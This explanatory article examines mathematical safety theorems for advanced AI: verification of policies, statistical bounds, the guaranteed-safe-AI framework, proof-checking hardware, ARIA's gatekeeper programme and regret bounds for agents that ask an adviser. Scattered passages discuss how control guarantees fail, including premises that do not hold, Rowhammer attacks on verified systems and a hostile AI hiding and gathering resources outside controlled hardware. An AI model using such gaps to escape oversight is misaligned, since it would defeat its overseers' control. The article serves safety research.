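# Safety theorems for advanced AI and what current verification results can contribute to them

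## What a safety theorem states and what it assumes

A safety theorem for an AI system is a proved mathematical statement that the system has a specified safety property under specified assumptions about its environment. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which engineers prove that a program or circuit meets a written requirement. Some researchers hope to use the same approach to prove, before switching on a very capable AI system, that it will not cause serious harm. They disagree about what the theorem should cover. Candidates include the harm a system could do in a mathematical model of the world, the goals it keeps as it changes, and the honesty of its answers. Existing proofs cover much less, such as the decisions of one small neural network or the motion of one controlled machine.

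Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) is to build systems that provably satisfy human-specified requirements. They also argued that advanced AI would itself soon make the proofs feasible. Current systems are far from that goal. Researchers who met at a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur in February 2025 wrote in *Science of Safe AI* (2025) that today's complex models come with no safety guarantees for their predictions.

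### The general form

Nearly every result and every hope in this area fits one pattern. For a system *S* and an environment *E*:

> If assumptions *A* hold of *S* and *E*, then property *P* holds, either always or with probability at least 1 − δ.

Here δ is a small number, say 0.001. If *A* is false of the real system, the theorem is still true but does not establish whether *P* holds. A *premise* is an assumption that a theorem needs and that somebody has to establish separately before relying on the conclusion.

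The version with δ also does not specify what is random. If a manufacturer claims that a robot is safe with probability 0.999, this could mean that 999 trips in 1,000 go well, or that the training procedure produces a flawless robot 999 times in 1,000 and a dangerous one otherwise. The difference matters to a customer who buys only one robot.

A small delivery robot in a hospital can illustrate the remaining terms. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including the robot's position and speed and the positions of people and trolleys. The robot's *policy*, often a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose an action (forward, turn, stop) from what it observes. A *trajectory* is the alternating sequence of states and actions as the robot runs, written *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂ and so on.

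Theorists usually model this as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition rule *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that gives the probability of moving to state *s*′ when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A robot that sees only a sensor reading, rather than the whole state, strictly needs a "partially observable" version. The transition rule is one example of a *world model*, a mathematical description, which may be wrong, of how the environment responds to the system's actions.

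A *specification* is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or effects are acceptable, for instance "at every time *t* the gap between the robot and the nearest object is above zero". A *verifier* is a procedure that proves that a system meets its specification, or checks such a proof. A *sound* verifier never certifies a false property, and a *complete* one settles every case it is given. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that certifies nothing is sound and one that answers at random is complete. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can be both sound and complete for arbitrary computer programs and any non-trivial property of what they compute. For one fixed neural network and a simple property, both can be possible, but the computing time may grow very quickly with the size of the network, so many practical verifiers stay sound and sometimes answer "unknown".

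### Three statements about one robot

Suppose the hospital robot has a distance sensor that reaches one metre ahead, and somebody proves that its policy π never chooses forward when the sensor shows an obstacle. In symbols, π(*o*) ≠ forward for every reading *o* in the set that counts as "obstacle". This is *single-decision verification*, a proof that a policy picks no forbidden action for any input in a given set. Such a proof does not cover what happens after the decision, so this one includes no model of the floor, the robot's wheels or people.

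Suppose the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The stopping distance from speed *v* with deceleration *a* is *v*²/(2*a*), which here is 2 metres. If an obstacle appears 1 metre ahead, the policy picks "stop" at once, as the theorem requires, and the robot still hits the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second. The proof is correct, but "never collides" is a different statement. Proving it requires *closed-loop verification*, which covers whole trajectories of the policy and its environment acting on each other.

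The smaller result can still help prove the larger one. If the robot's speed is capped at 1 metre per second, it needs half a metre to brake, plus the 0.2 metres it travels in the 0.2 seconds before the brakes engage. The total, 0.7 metres, is less than the sensor's range. The single-decision proof then implies that the robot never runs into anything ahead of it, given three premises: every command other than forward applies the brakes, the sensor registers everything in the robot's path within a metre, and the objects stand still. A glass door can violate the second premise, and a running child violates the third.

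The implication also fails in the other direction. A robot that creeps up to a wall and stops a centimetre short never collides, even though it keeps choosing to move forward with an obstacle in view.

"Never causes harm" is even harder to prove. The robot can avoid every collision and still park across a fire exit or bring a patient someone else's tablets, while a soft bump against a curtain is a collision that harms nobody. A proof would need both a world model that includes patients and a definition of harm. *Science of Safe AI* reports that workshop participants found no single concise meaning of "safety". Their definitions ranged from explicit constraints, such as a car never driving above the speed limit, to "bad things do not happen". They agreed that context decides how bad an action is. For example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less damage than one that spills it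 in the home of a person who needs assistance. So harm cannot be defined as a fixed set of robot positions and speeds.

These statements differ in the system they describe, the environment they assume, the property they assert, and the strength of the assertion. The same four distinctions apply to any other claimed proof of safety.

| Statement | System | Environment | Property | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
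| Never chooses forward when the sensor shows an obstacle | The policy alone | None, only a set of sensor readings | No forbidden choice | Every reading in the set |
| Never collides | Policy, sensor, wheels and brakes | A model of the floor and of how objects move | No contact at any time | Every trajectory in the model, or a share of at least 1 − δ |
| Never causes harm | The robot and everything it carries or sets off | The hospital, including how people react | No effect that counts as harm | Open until somebody supplies the definition and the model |

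It is quite possible to prove the top row and advertise the bottom one, without a single false step in the mathematics.

### Proof, statistical bound and test

An alternative to proof is to run the robot and observe it. A single collision refutes the claim that it never collides. Tests without a collision can't prove the claim, but they do support an easily calculated statistical bound on the probability of a collision.

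Let *p* be the unknown probability that a trip ends in a collision. If the trips are independent, the chance of *n* clean trips in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives, for small *p*, *p* ≈ ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trips, the engineer can put the collision rate below roughly one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the method, in that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trips.

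A bound of 1 in 1,000 on the probability of a collision per trip still allows about 100 collisions a day if the hospital chain buys 1,000 robots and each makes 100 trips a day.

The bound also holds only for the distribution of trips that the engineer tested. Suppose one trip in 10,000 passes a glass door, and the robot hits every glass door it meets. The chance of 3,000 clean trips is still 74%, and the resulting bound of one in 1,000 is correct, since the true rate is one in 10,000. If the hospital then opens a new wing where half the trips pass a glass door, half the trips there will end in a collision. The bound doesn't cover them because the 3,000 tested trips contained no information about the new wing. A malicious visitor who steers the robot towards glass can raise the rate to 100%.

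A proof over a set of inputs covers all of them, however rarely they occur. *Science of Safe AI* reports that such worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain, partly because the methods scale badly and partly because they need assumptions about the environment. It considers probabilistic guarantees more feasible for complex systems, but warns that they can miss rare events, rest on assumptions about inputs that may fail in practice, and are hard to combine in larger systems. One reason they are hard to combine is that the bounds on failure add up. If each of 1,000 steps may fail with probability up to 0.001, the only general bound on the chance that some step fails is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which rules nothing out. The report still calls testing crucial, and it also warns that designers who overestimate worst cases may build systems so cautious that they become less safe. For example, a robot that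 stops unnecessarily could block a stretcher.

### Why anyone wants theorems, and whether anyone knows which

DragonGod, a pseudonymous student of theoretical computer science and self-described aspiring alignment theorist, gives a short version of the case for theorems about existential safety, meaning that a system will not destroy humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. In DragonGod's view, an argument for existential safety must still hold as the system becomes more capable and in surroundings far from those of its training. It must justify very high confidence, all things considered, because humanity may not be able to recover from a failure. Ideally, it would also apply to any successors the system helps build.

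DragonGod left open whether the argument must also survive adversarial optimisation, a deliberate search for ways to break the safety property, and asked other forum users this as a separate question on 9 February 2023. A system that is trying to break its own safety properties is not safe, so assuming such a system means assuming that the design has already failed.

The 3/*n* bound does badly on this list because a more capable version is a new system, a new setting is a new distribution, and an adversary can pick the one bad case in 10,000 every time. But a proof does not automatically do better. A theorem about one particular network stops applying as soon as further training changes that network. To hold under scaling, the theorem must define *S* as a whole class of systems, such as everything a given training process could produce, and proving that is much harder than proving anything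 in the robot example.

DragonGod conceded that theorems matter less if AI improves gradually, because developers can then learn from each generation before they deploy the next, and expected gradual progress. But DragonGod argued that the danger is concentrated in scenarios where progress is sudden and data are scarce. One critic argued instead that people who believe they have only one attempt should work on getting more, since something unexpected will happen whatever they have proved. They disagree mostly about how AI will develop, and no theorem will settle that.

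Readers of Cinera's Effective Altruism Forum post *a brief case for theorems* disagreed about how much formal proof has helped with safety and security. One considered crash tests, burglary, nuclear launch codes and several other kinds of security, and could not think of any where it had helped much. Others cited cryptography and high-security computer systems, and one cited planes and trains, admitting that the evidence was anecdotal. Another objected that proofs have mostly failed in deep learning because useful ones are rarely tractable for such complex systems. These claims can all be true, because a proof needs an exactly stated requirement. Designers can write one for a cipher, but nobody has done so for protection against burglary.

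A commenter told DragonGod that nobody currently knows which theorems to prove, and that formulating the right one is probably harder than proving it. DragonGod strongly disagreed, claiming to have a good idea of the *kind* of theorem to look for, but conceded that no theorem had yet been formulated and attributed this to personally needing more mathematics. The rebuttal is weak because a general direction of search is not a specification. Specialists at the workshop two years later also had trouble defining safety, which is some evidence for the commenter's view. A participant in the discussion of *a brief case for theorems*, who was friendlier to proofs than the commenter, also thought that stating the theorem and setting up its lemmas can be most of the work.

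The same commenter added that a full proof may be unnecessary, and offered to switch on an AI that is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians widely believe this conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but have not proved it. DragonGod generalized the example to theorems of the form "*X* implies that the system is safe", and observed that such a theorem is most useful when *X* is considerably more credible than the system's safety was before the theorem was proved.

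Once *X* is proved to imply safety, the probability that the system is safe must be at least the probability of *X*. That is a great gain if *X* is Goldbach's conjecture, very little if *X* is "the training data contained every situation that matters", and nothing if *X* merely restates that the system is safe. The guaranteed minimum also falls as uncertain premises are added. With ten premises, each 99% credible, it is 90%, and with thirty it is 70%. Someone who was confident that the system is dangerous can instead treat the theorem as a reason to doubt *X*.

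The Goldbach commenter thought that a safety theorem can still help when some of its premises are false. The example was a proof that software is corrigible (that it lets its overseers correct it or shut it down) in a world of Newtonian physics, which could be strong evidence about the real, quantum world. Another commenter imagined a case where a false premise leads to a false conclusion. A team uses differential equations and an automated proof checker to prove that its training process must yield a corrigible AI. But the equations describe a smooth path, while real training moves in finite steps, and at one delicate point this difference leads the real run to an AI that isn't corrigible. The commenter thought this particular accident unlikely, but listed others, including rounding errors, flipped bits, and contractors who forget part of the training schedule.

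DragonGod saw this as just theorem-proving done badly, and proposed starting from minimal premises that do describe our universe, checking them empirically, and building up from there, much as the standard models of computation describe real computers well enough to be useful. DragonGod acknowledged that minimal premises are also true of many other universes, so the theorems may not yield very strong conclusions about this one.

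## Guaranteed safe AI and its bound on harm relative to a world model

The most developed proposal for a safety theorem includes a description of our universe in its premises, whereas DragonGod wanted minimal premises. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a family of designs that each have a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro. Several already had their own safety agendas, which the paper brings under one definition.

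Let π be the policy and *m* the world model. The specification ψ assigns to the pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, for instance the probability that the policy causes harm in that model. The verifier computes this number, or a range for it, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies within permitted limits. If *b* is the upper limit on harm, the theorem becomes:

> In world model *m*, the probability that policy π causes harm is at most *b*.

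Ideally, the public would settle *b* by collective deliberation.

A plain upper limit can forbid a helpful machine. Suppose 2% of the patients on a ward fall in a given week, and a robot that fetches things for them lowers this to 1.5%. A limit of 1% rules the robot out, although the ward is safer with it. Since ψ takes the whole policy as its input, it can instead compare π with a policy π₀ of doing nothing:

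> P(harm | π, *m*) − P(harm | π₀, *m*) ≤ *b*

The robot now passes even with *b* = 0. So does a robot that prevents ten falls but trips five patients who would not otherwise have fallen. To exclude the second robot, the specification has to distinguish falls the robot caused from falls it failed to prevent, which requires a formal definition of causation. Joseph Halpern, one of the co-authors, has worked on such definitions.

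The theorem does not depend on how the AI was built. A developer can prove the bound once for a finished policy, or have the verifier check each output before it takes effect. If the verifier checks each output, the developer does not need to understand how the network works, because the theorem is about the network and the verifier together.

### The world model

Without a world model, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, like the proof that the hospital robot never chooses forward when it senses an obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give if they worked. Level 0 has no model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 2, a learned system generates causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to models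 from the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 has no model because the proof covers every possible world. For example, a correct sorting program puts a list in order in any universe where it can be run.

An abstraction is sound if it omits detail but still allows everything the real system can do. Suppose an engineer divides a corridor into squares and records only which square a robot occupies. If the real robot can slide from one square to another, the coarse model must allow that move. A proof that no path in the coarse model reaches a staircase then also holds for the real robot.

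The paper puts models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5, and its examples include aircraft controllers, self-driving cars and epidemic simulators. That seems too high, at least for epidemic simulators, which are not derived from the laws of physics and look closer to level 3.

Human behaviour is the hardest part of most world models. An accurate and readable model of it may be impossible, and would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence (AGI). The proposal is therefore to treat human behaviour as *Knightian* uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which is uncertainty that nobody can put probabilities on. To allow for this, the formal definition lets a world model return a set of probability distributions for what happens next, and the verifier must establish the property for all of them.

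Suppose the robot's sensor fails on one trip in 1,000, a rate that engineers have measured, and that the robot hits someone only if the sensor fails while a person steps out of a doorway. Nobody knows how often people step out. An engineer who guesses one trip in 100 gets a collision probability of 1 in 100,000, but that result depends on the guess. A verifier that covers every possible behaviour has to allow for somebody stepping out every time, so it gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, which holds even if visitors start stepping out on purpose.

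The disadvantage is excessive caution. If the model lets people do anything, someone can throw themselves under the wheels, so no robot that moves will pass verification. Somebody has to decide which behaviour to exclude, and the guarantee then assumes that people won't behave in those ways.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex for any such model by arguing that the proof can take the model's unreliability into account. Suppose that at each of *n* steps, the model is wrong with probability at most ε, given that it has been right so far. A policy that always meets its specification in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and ten decisions a second, this bound is 94% for one minute of operation and less than 3% for one hour. To reach 99% for an hour, ε has to be about one in 3.6 million.

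"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also suggests monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong, with a backup controller that can take over, because simply switching a system off can be dangerous, as with a self-driving car at speed. It also suggests running the system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This makes each proof easier, but sixty one-minute runs are no safer than a one-hour run unless somebody corrects the model in between. ε may also be too low. If developers pick the policy that scores best in the model, they favour policies that score well because of the model's mistakes, so an error rate measured in ordinary use may not apply.

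They also reply that the worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, so a world in which AI is that dangerous must be predictable enough to model. This is only partly convincing, because a planner needs just one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to bound all the consequences that matter, including side effects the planner never considered.

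They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model just makes them explicit. That is true, but some approaches need far less detailed assumptions. A drug trial can show that a pill is reasonably safe without a model of the human body, because it observes the pill's effects in patients directly. But it can't show that the pill is safe for patients unlike those who took part.

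### The specification

Specifications also have a scale, from 0 (none) to 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context). At level 1, human judges rate the system by intuition, and at level 2, an opaque AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. Level 3 consists of hand-written formal rules for limited properties, which are routine for engineers who design controllers. Level 6 requires hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties, which are not routine.

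The levels in between divide the work between people and AI. At level 5, AI writes the specification in parts, which people audit. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks define some of its terms. For example, the formula might forbid contact with a person, while a network classifies which objects are people. The theorem then covers contact only with what the network classifies as a person, which may exclude a patient under a blanket.

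Specifications are harder to write for systems with more open-ended jobs. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on the recipient. Aspirin, for example, is fine for most people but dangerous for someone with a bleeding disorder. They mention the alternative of requiring that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Proving this would require some way to identify a network's beliefs, and the proof would not cover harmful advice that the chatbot mistakenly "believes" to be safe.

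Another option is to learn the specification from human behaviour or feedback. But even infinite data may not determine a unique reward function (a numerical score for outcomes), and the learned function is usually hard to interpret. A designer can also choose a condition that is sufficient for safety and easier to state, such as requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence anything outside its task. Such conditions tend to exclude useful systems as well as unsafe ones.

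A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. "The car does not hit anyone" is a statement about positions, but nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every camera image. A proof that the car does not hit anyone must still connect recognition to positions, so it needs a premise about the camera's errors.

Unlike a reward function, a specification in this framework must be bounded, so that a system can satisfy it completely and has no pressure to optimise further. For example, a specification could be "keep the collision probability below one in a million" but not "make the patients as happy as possible".

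### The verifier

The scale for verifiers has eleven levels, numbered 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 3 are tests, from improvised ones to templates a computer fills in at random. At levels 4 and 5, an automated tool searches for inputs that make the system fail, and at level 5 it can also inspect the system's internal states. The methods at levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof that this probability is zero is a special case. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read.

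Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, but their definition of guaranteed safe AI also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit. A method that would eventually find every fault is of little use to a developer who has to decide by a deadline whether to release a system, because it may not have found them all by then.

A proof doesn't have to be readable, because people can rely on a proof checker of a few hundred lines instead of reading it. Finding the proof is harder, and takes a great deal of specialist labour even for simple properties of ordinary software. The paper proposes training AI provers that know only mathematics and computer science, and so have little knowledge they could use to seek power. One model would translate informal mathematics into formal statements, another would try to prove them, and both would train on the successes.

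In this loop, a formal statement counts as a correct translation if the prover can prove it and it is useful for proving other statements, as its informal counterpart is. That test may be good enough for mathematics, but it isn't for a safety specification, because a wrong translation of "harm" can still be provable. So better provers help most with the verifier, and much less with the world model and the safety specification.

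### Screening DNA orders

One of the paper's examples is a screening system for DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that people could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept sequences that benefit health. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each sequence, a "bioengineering agent" must verify that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. The example is only a few lines long and doesn't spell out most of the theorem.

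Let *H* be the event that someone uses the sequence *x* to do harm. The machine may make *x* only if P(*H* | make *x*) ≤ *b* under every distribution that the world model allows. This limit applies to each order separately, so if *b* is one in a million, the proof guarantees only that the total risk over 10,000 orders is at most 1 in 100.

The probability also depends on who the customer is, which a model of how structure relates to disease does not include. A cautious verifier would assume the worst possible customer, so vaccine researchers, who often need pieces of a pathogen, might have their orders refused. That would violate the other half of the specification. The biology is also hard to model. According to a footnote in the paper, even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, since this depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce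 from physics.

Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a much easier goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Omohundro has suggested another, a machine that makes only sequences digitally signed by a body responsible for safety.

| Guarantee | What the model must describe | Where the judgement about harm comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes nothing on a list of pathogens | The machine and the list | The people who write the list |
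| The machine makes nothing without a valid signature | The machine, its cryptographic keys and ways to tamper with it | The people who sign |
| The machine makes nothing whose risk of harmful use exceeds *b* | The machine, human biology and what customers do | The specification and the world model |

The proofs in the first two rows are within reach of known methods because people make the biological judgement beforehand. Errors in that judgement carry over to the proofs. For example, a new pathogen won't be on any list, and an official can sign the wrong file.

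### Hardware that runs only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce the proofs. Their scheme builds on *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. The processor checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof passes. Drones, robots and factories would similarly check a formal rule, or "provable contract", before each physical action. Further rules would restrict changes to the contracts.

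The scheme takes advantage of proofs being hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, fits into 300 lines of Python and runs in linear time. People could therefore use a program from an AI they distrust, since a false proof would fail the check.

Most deployed programs would be ordinary code with proofs rather than neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover algorithms, and other AI tools would turn these into code and proofs, while people kept control of the specifications. Nobody has yet converted a large language model into ordinary code that does the same work, and the plan requires such conversions for the most capable systems.

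They call this the only path to *guaranteed* control because they expect malicious AGIs to find the vulnerabilities of any system that has no proof of safety. Omohundro has supported the claim with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. But a system can be safe without being safe in every such model. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and launches a missile if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the program never launches the missile, but by Gödel's second *incompleteness* theorem ZFC cannot prove this. The program would then be safe without a proof in ZFC, and its logic would have no vulnerability for an adversary to find. The example does not affect Omohundro's more practical argument that engineers can choose designs whose safety is easy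 to prove and refuse to deploy the others.

Even perfect enforcement guarantees only what the specification states. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that for 15 years the code meant to prevent unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A theorem that no missile launches without the correct code could have been true that whole time, even though the code was easy to guess.

The scheme also requires global standards for everyone who makes powerful hardware. The standards would apply first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to AI chips and the factories that make them. They would not cover the machines people already own. In 2024 Omohundro himself pointed out that a capable open model could run on a $90 computer, and he considered the transition period the most dangerous one because a hostile AI could hide and gather resources outside the controlled hardware.

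### Whether the proofs reach the world

Tegmark and Omohundro believe that physical, digital and even social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Critics respond that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has ever produced a formal guarantee for a machine at work in the physical world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, used a formal tool to verify the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof covered the computer's internal logic, but not physical faults such as a defective transistor, or the landing itself. By one analysis of Mars probes, programming faults make up only about a fifth of the risk of failure.

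The proponents' own work also contains evidence for this objection. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses the same memory cells until bits flip in neighbouring cells. This cannot happen in the digital model of the chip. Omohundro proposes extending the model to include the electrical behaviour of the memory, which would deal with Rowhammer but leave open whether attackers could exploit lower-level physical effects that the new model omits.

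Omohundro compares the project to bridge-building. Engineers have equations, tables of materials and rules whose limits they know, and bridges designed this way can stand for centuries. If the rules were formal, anyone could check that a design follows them. But existing rules work because the engineer wants the bridge to stay up. Somebody who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro accepts this and concludes that designers need proofs against every attack open to a specified class of adversaries. Those proofs would still not cover adversaries that the specification leaves out.

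The debate over the 2024 collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge shows how much a safety proof depends on the choice of model. The bridge fell after a container ship lost power and drifted into a pier. Omohundro saw the accident as a case for provable design of both ship and bridge. A sceptic answered that nobody can prove from basic physics that a ship will keep its power, and that a proof from a circuit diagram is trivial because such diagrams leave out power failures. Omohundro agreed that designers cannot prevent physical failures in general, and proposed bounding their probability and limiting the damage, which is a more modest and more plausible goal than proving failure impossible.

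The next difficulty is **complexity**. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, which is much simpler than a human one. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a virus can take years to appear. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI answer that nobody proposed to simulate whole bodies, and that the realistic goal is a narrow check of the kind in the table above. Both sides can cite the same paper, because it contains both the narrow check and the bound on all harmful applications. The critics are right about the bound, but their objection doesn't rule out the narrow check.

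Software has a version of the same problem. With enough effort, a programmer can prove that a program behaves as intended under any input, which also protects it from many attacks. It is far harder to prove that the program will never harm other software, because the proof would need a model of every machine the program can reach. For example, a series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server. Proving a safety theorem for an advanced AI is more like this second task, because the theorem is mostly about harm to others.

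Omohundro points out that some proofs do not require a simulation. A weight of mass *M* on a spring of stiffness *k* obeys *Mx*″ = −*kx*, where *x* is its displacement from its rest position. Its energy is *E* = ½*Mv*² + ½*kx*², where *v* is its velocity. The rate of change of *E* is *v*(*Mx*″ + *kx*), which is zero by the equation of motion. So *E* stays constant, and the weight can never move further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its rest position.

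The proof about the spring needs only an upper limit on the starting energy, not an exact position or speed. This partly answers another objection, that nobody could measure the starting state of a complex system well enough. For example, when Google scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data filled 1.4 petabytes, so a complete brain would take more than a billion terabytes at that rate. To apply the same kind of proof to another system, somebody has to find a quantity that behaves like energy. Researchers train neural certificates to serve as this quantity for some controlled machines, but nobody has one for a society with an AGI in it.

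Critics also doubt that AI will make the proofs easy in time, because if it takes an AGI to write the world models and specifications, they will be ready only after the danger has arrived. Hardware verification gives some idea of the effort proofs take now. In work published in 2023, proving that a circuit for double-precision division was correct took 7.5 hours of computing, and engineers still rely on simulation to check whole chips. Defenders reply that this effort is needed only once, since later proofs can reuse the result. They also expect AI to formalise the reasons why designers already believe a chip works. Both replies are reasonable for chips, but they are weaker for systems that no designer has a convincing reason to believe will work.

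A correct proof applies to a machine only if the machine matches the proof's description of it. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proof certificates will let rivals cooperate with little trust, as arms-control treaties have done. A rival can check the proof independently, but somebody has to inspect the machine to confirm that it is the one in the proof and has no hidden back door or manufacturing defect. Nuclear treaties rely on inspectors for much the same reason. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. Tamper-sensing hardware that erases its keys when opened would reduce the problem, but the customer must still trust that the hardware is genuine.

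### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, built a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI on these ideas, and Dalrymple wrote its founding thesis. The programme's central device was the "gatekeeper", which passes on an AI's output only after checking it against the specification and the world model.

In November 2025, ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the programme. Its new thesis, from May 2026, describes an international consensus on deploying AI behind gatekeepers as less likely than before, and focuses first on cybersecurity.

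The change makes sense given the objections. A gatekeeper protects the world only from the AI systems behind it, so a single country or company that doesn't use one can undo much of the benefit. But a hospital that replaces vulnerable software is better protected whatever anyone else does. Proofs about software are also easier, because software is made of symbols, and some software, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, has already been verified.

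Specifications remain a problem even here. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI engineer that replaces old software with a verified, bug-free version. The specification is the *intended* function of the old program, which an AI tool infers from the code. Old programs contain many unintended behaviours that other programs have come to depend on, so the tool or its users must decide which ones to keep.

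## Bounds on regret and harm for learning agents

The proofs in guaranteed safe AI start from a world model that has already been written or trained. Other theorems cover agents that learn from experience how their environment behaves. Such a theorem fixes a learning procedure and a set of possible environments, and its conclusion holds in all of them, without anyone having to know in advance which policy the agent will learn. Because further learning doesn't change the procedure, this goes some way towards the theorem DragonGod hoped for, one that still holds as a system becomes more capable.

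### Regret and the two doors

Many of these theorems bound *regret*, which is how much less an agent achieves than the best policy for its environment would have achieved. The independent researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), defined it for an agent that receives a reward *r*ₙ between 0 and 1 at each step *n*. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the utility of a trajectory is

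> *U* = (1 − γ)(*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …)

The factor 1 − γ keeps *U* between 0 and 1, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, or the agent's horizon. The regret of policy π in environment *M* is

> Reg(π, *M*) = max over π′ of E[*U* | π′, *M*] − E[*U* | π, *M*]

A regret bound vanishes if it goes to zero as the horizon grows. The learner then does almost as well in the long run as if it had known its environment from the start.

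A regret bound limits average loss. If the hospital robot has a horizon of 10,000 trips and its regret is at most 1%, it can lose about 100 trips' worth of reward. If a delivery scores 1 and a collision scores 0, 100 collisions are within the bound. The bound rules out that many collisions only if the reward penalizes a collision far more than a missed delivery.

Some mistakes are also irreversible. Suppose the robot must open one of two doors that look the same. One leads to a ward, where it earns a reward of 1 at every step. The other leads to a staircase, where it falls and earns 0 forever after. If the robot opens the left door with probability *p*, its regret is 1 − *p* when the ward is on the left and *p* when the ward is on the right. These add up to 1, so the regret is at least ½ in at least one of the two environments, however long the horizon. Waiting in the corridor earns nothing,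 and the robot can learn which door is safe only by opening one.

Kosoy calls a state like the bottom of the stairs a *trap*. Theorists usually assume that there are no traps, or that the agent goes back to the start after each episode. Others judge the agent only on how well it does from its current state, so a robot at the bottom of the stairs has no further regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for these settings explore by trying everything, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. They are therefore acceptable for board games but not for surgery.

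### Asking an adviser

Kosoy avoids the trap by letting the agent delegate any step to an adviser, who acts on its behalf while it watches. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value. They must also take an optimal action with at least some small probability ε, so they can act suboptimally most of the time.

The agent starts with *N* hypotheses, each of which describes both an environment and how the adviser would behave in it. From time to time it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It discards any hypothesis whose probability becomes very small. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates to the adviser.

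In the two-door example, the adviser goes left under one hypothesis and right under the other. Neither door passes the check, so the robot delegates. The adviser opens the left door, which refutes the second hypothesis, and the robot needs no more help.

Kosoy proved that regret under this scheme shrinks at least as fast as (1 − γ)^¼, while the number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^−¼. If the horizon is 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls by a factor of ten and the number of delegations rises about tenfold. Low regret also limits the chance of disaster here. If an early fall eliminates all the robot's future reward, a regret of 1% means the probability of such a fall is at most about 1%.

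The bound is weak for realistic numbers, though. It contains a factor of *N*^1.5, so with 1,000 hypotheses, and assuming the unspecified constant is about 1, it is informative only when the horizon exceeds 10¹⁸ steps, or about three billion years at ten steps a second. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the proof does not justify relying on that. The theorem also requires finite numbers of states and actions.

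Later work relaxes the limit on states. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) showed that in general an algorithm either keeps asking its mentor for help forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If situations have nothing in common, the mentor's answer in one doesn't help in the next. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, asking for help makes that class learnable even when mistakes can be catastrophic.

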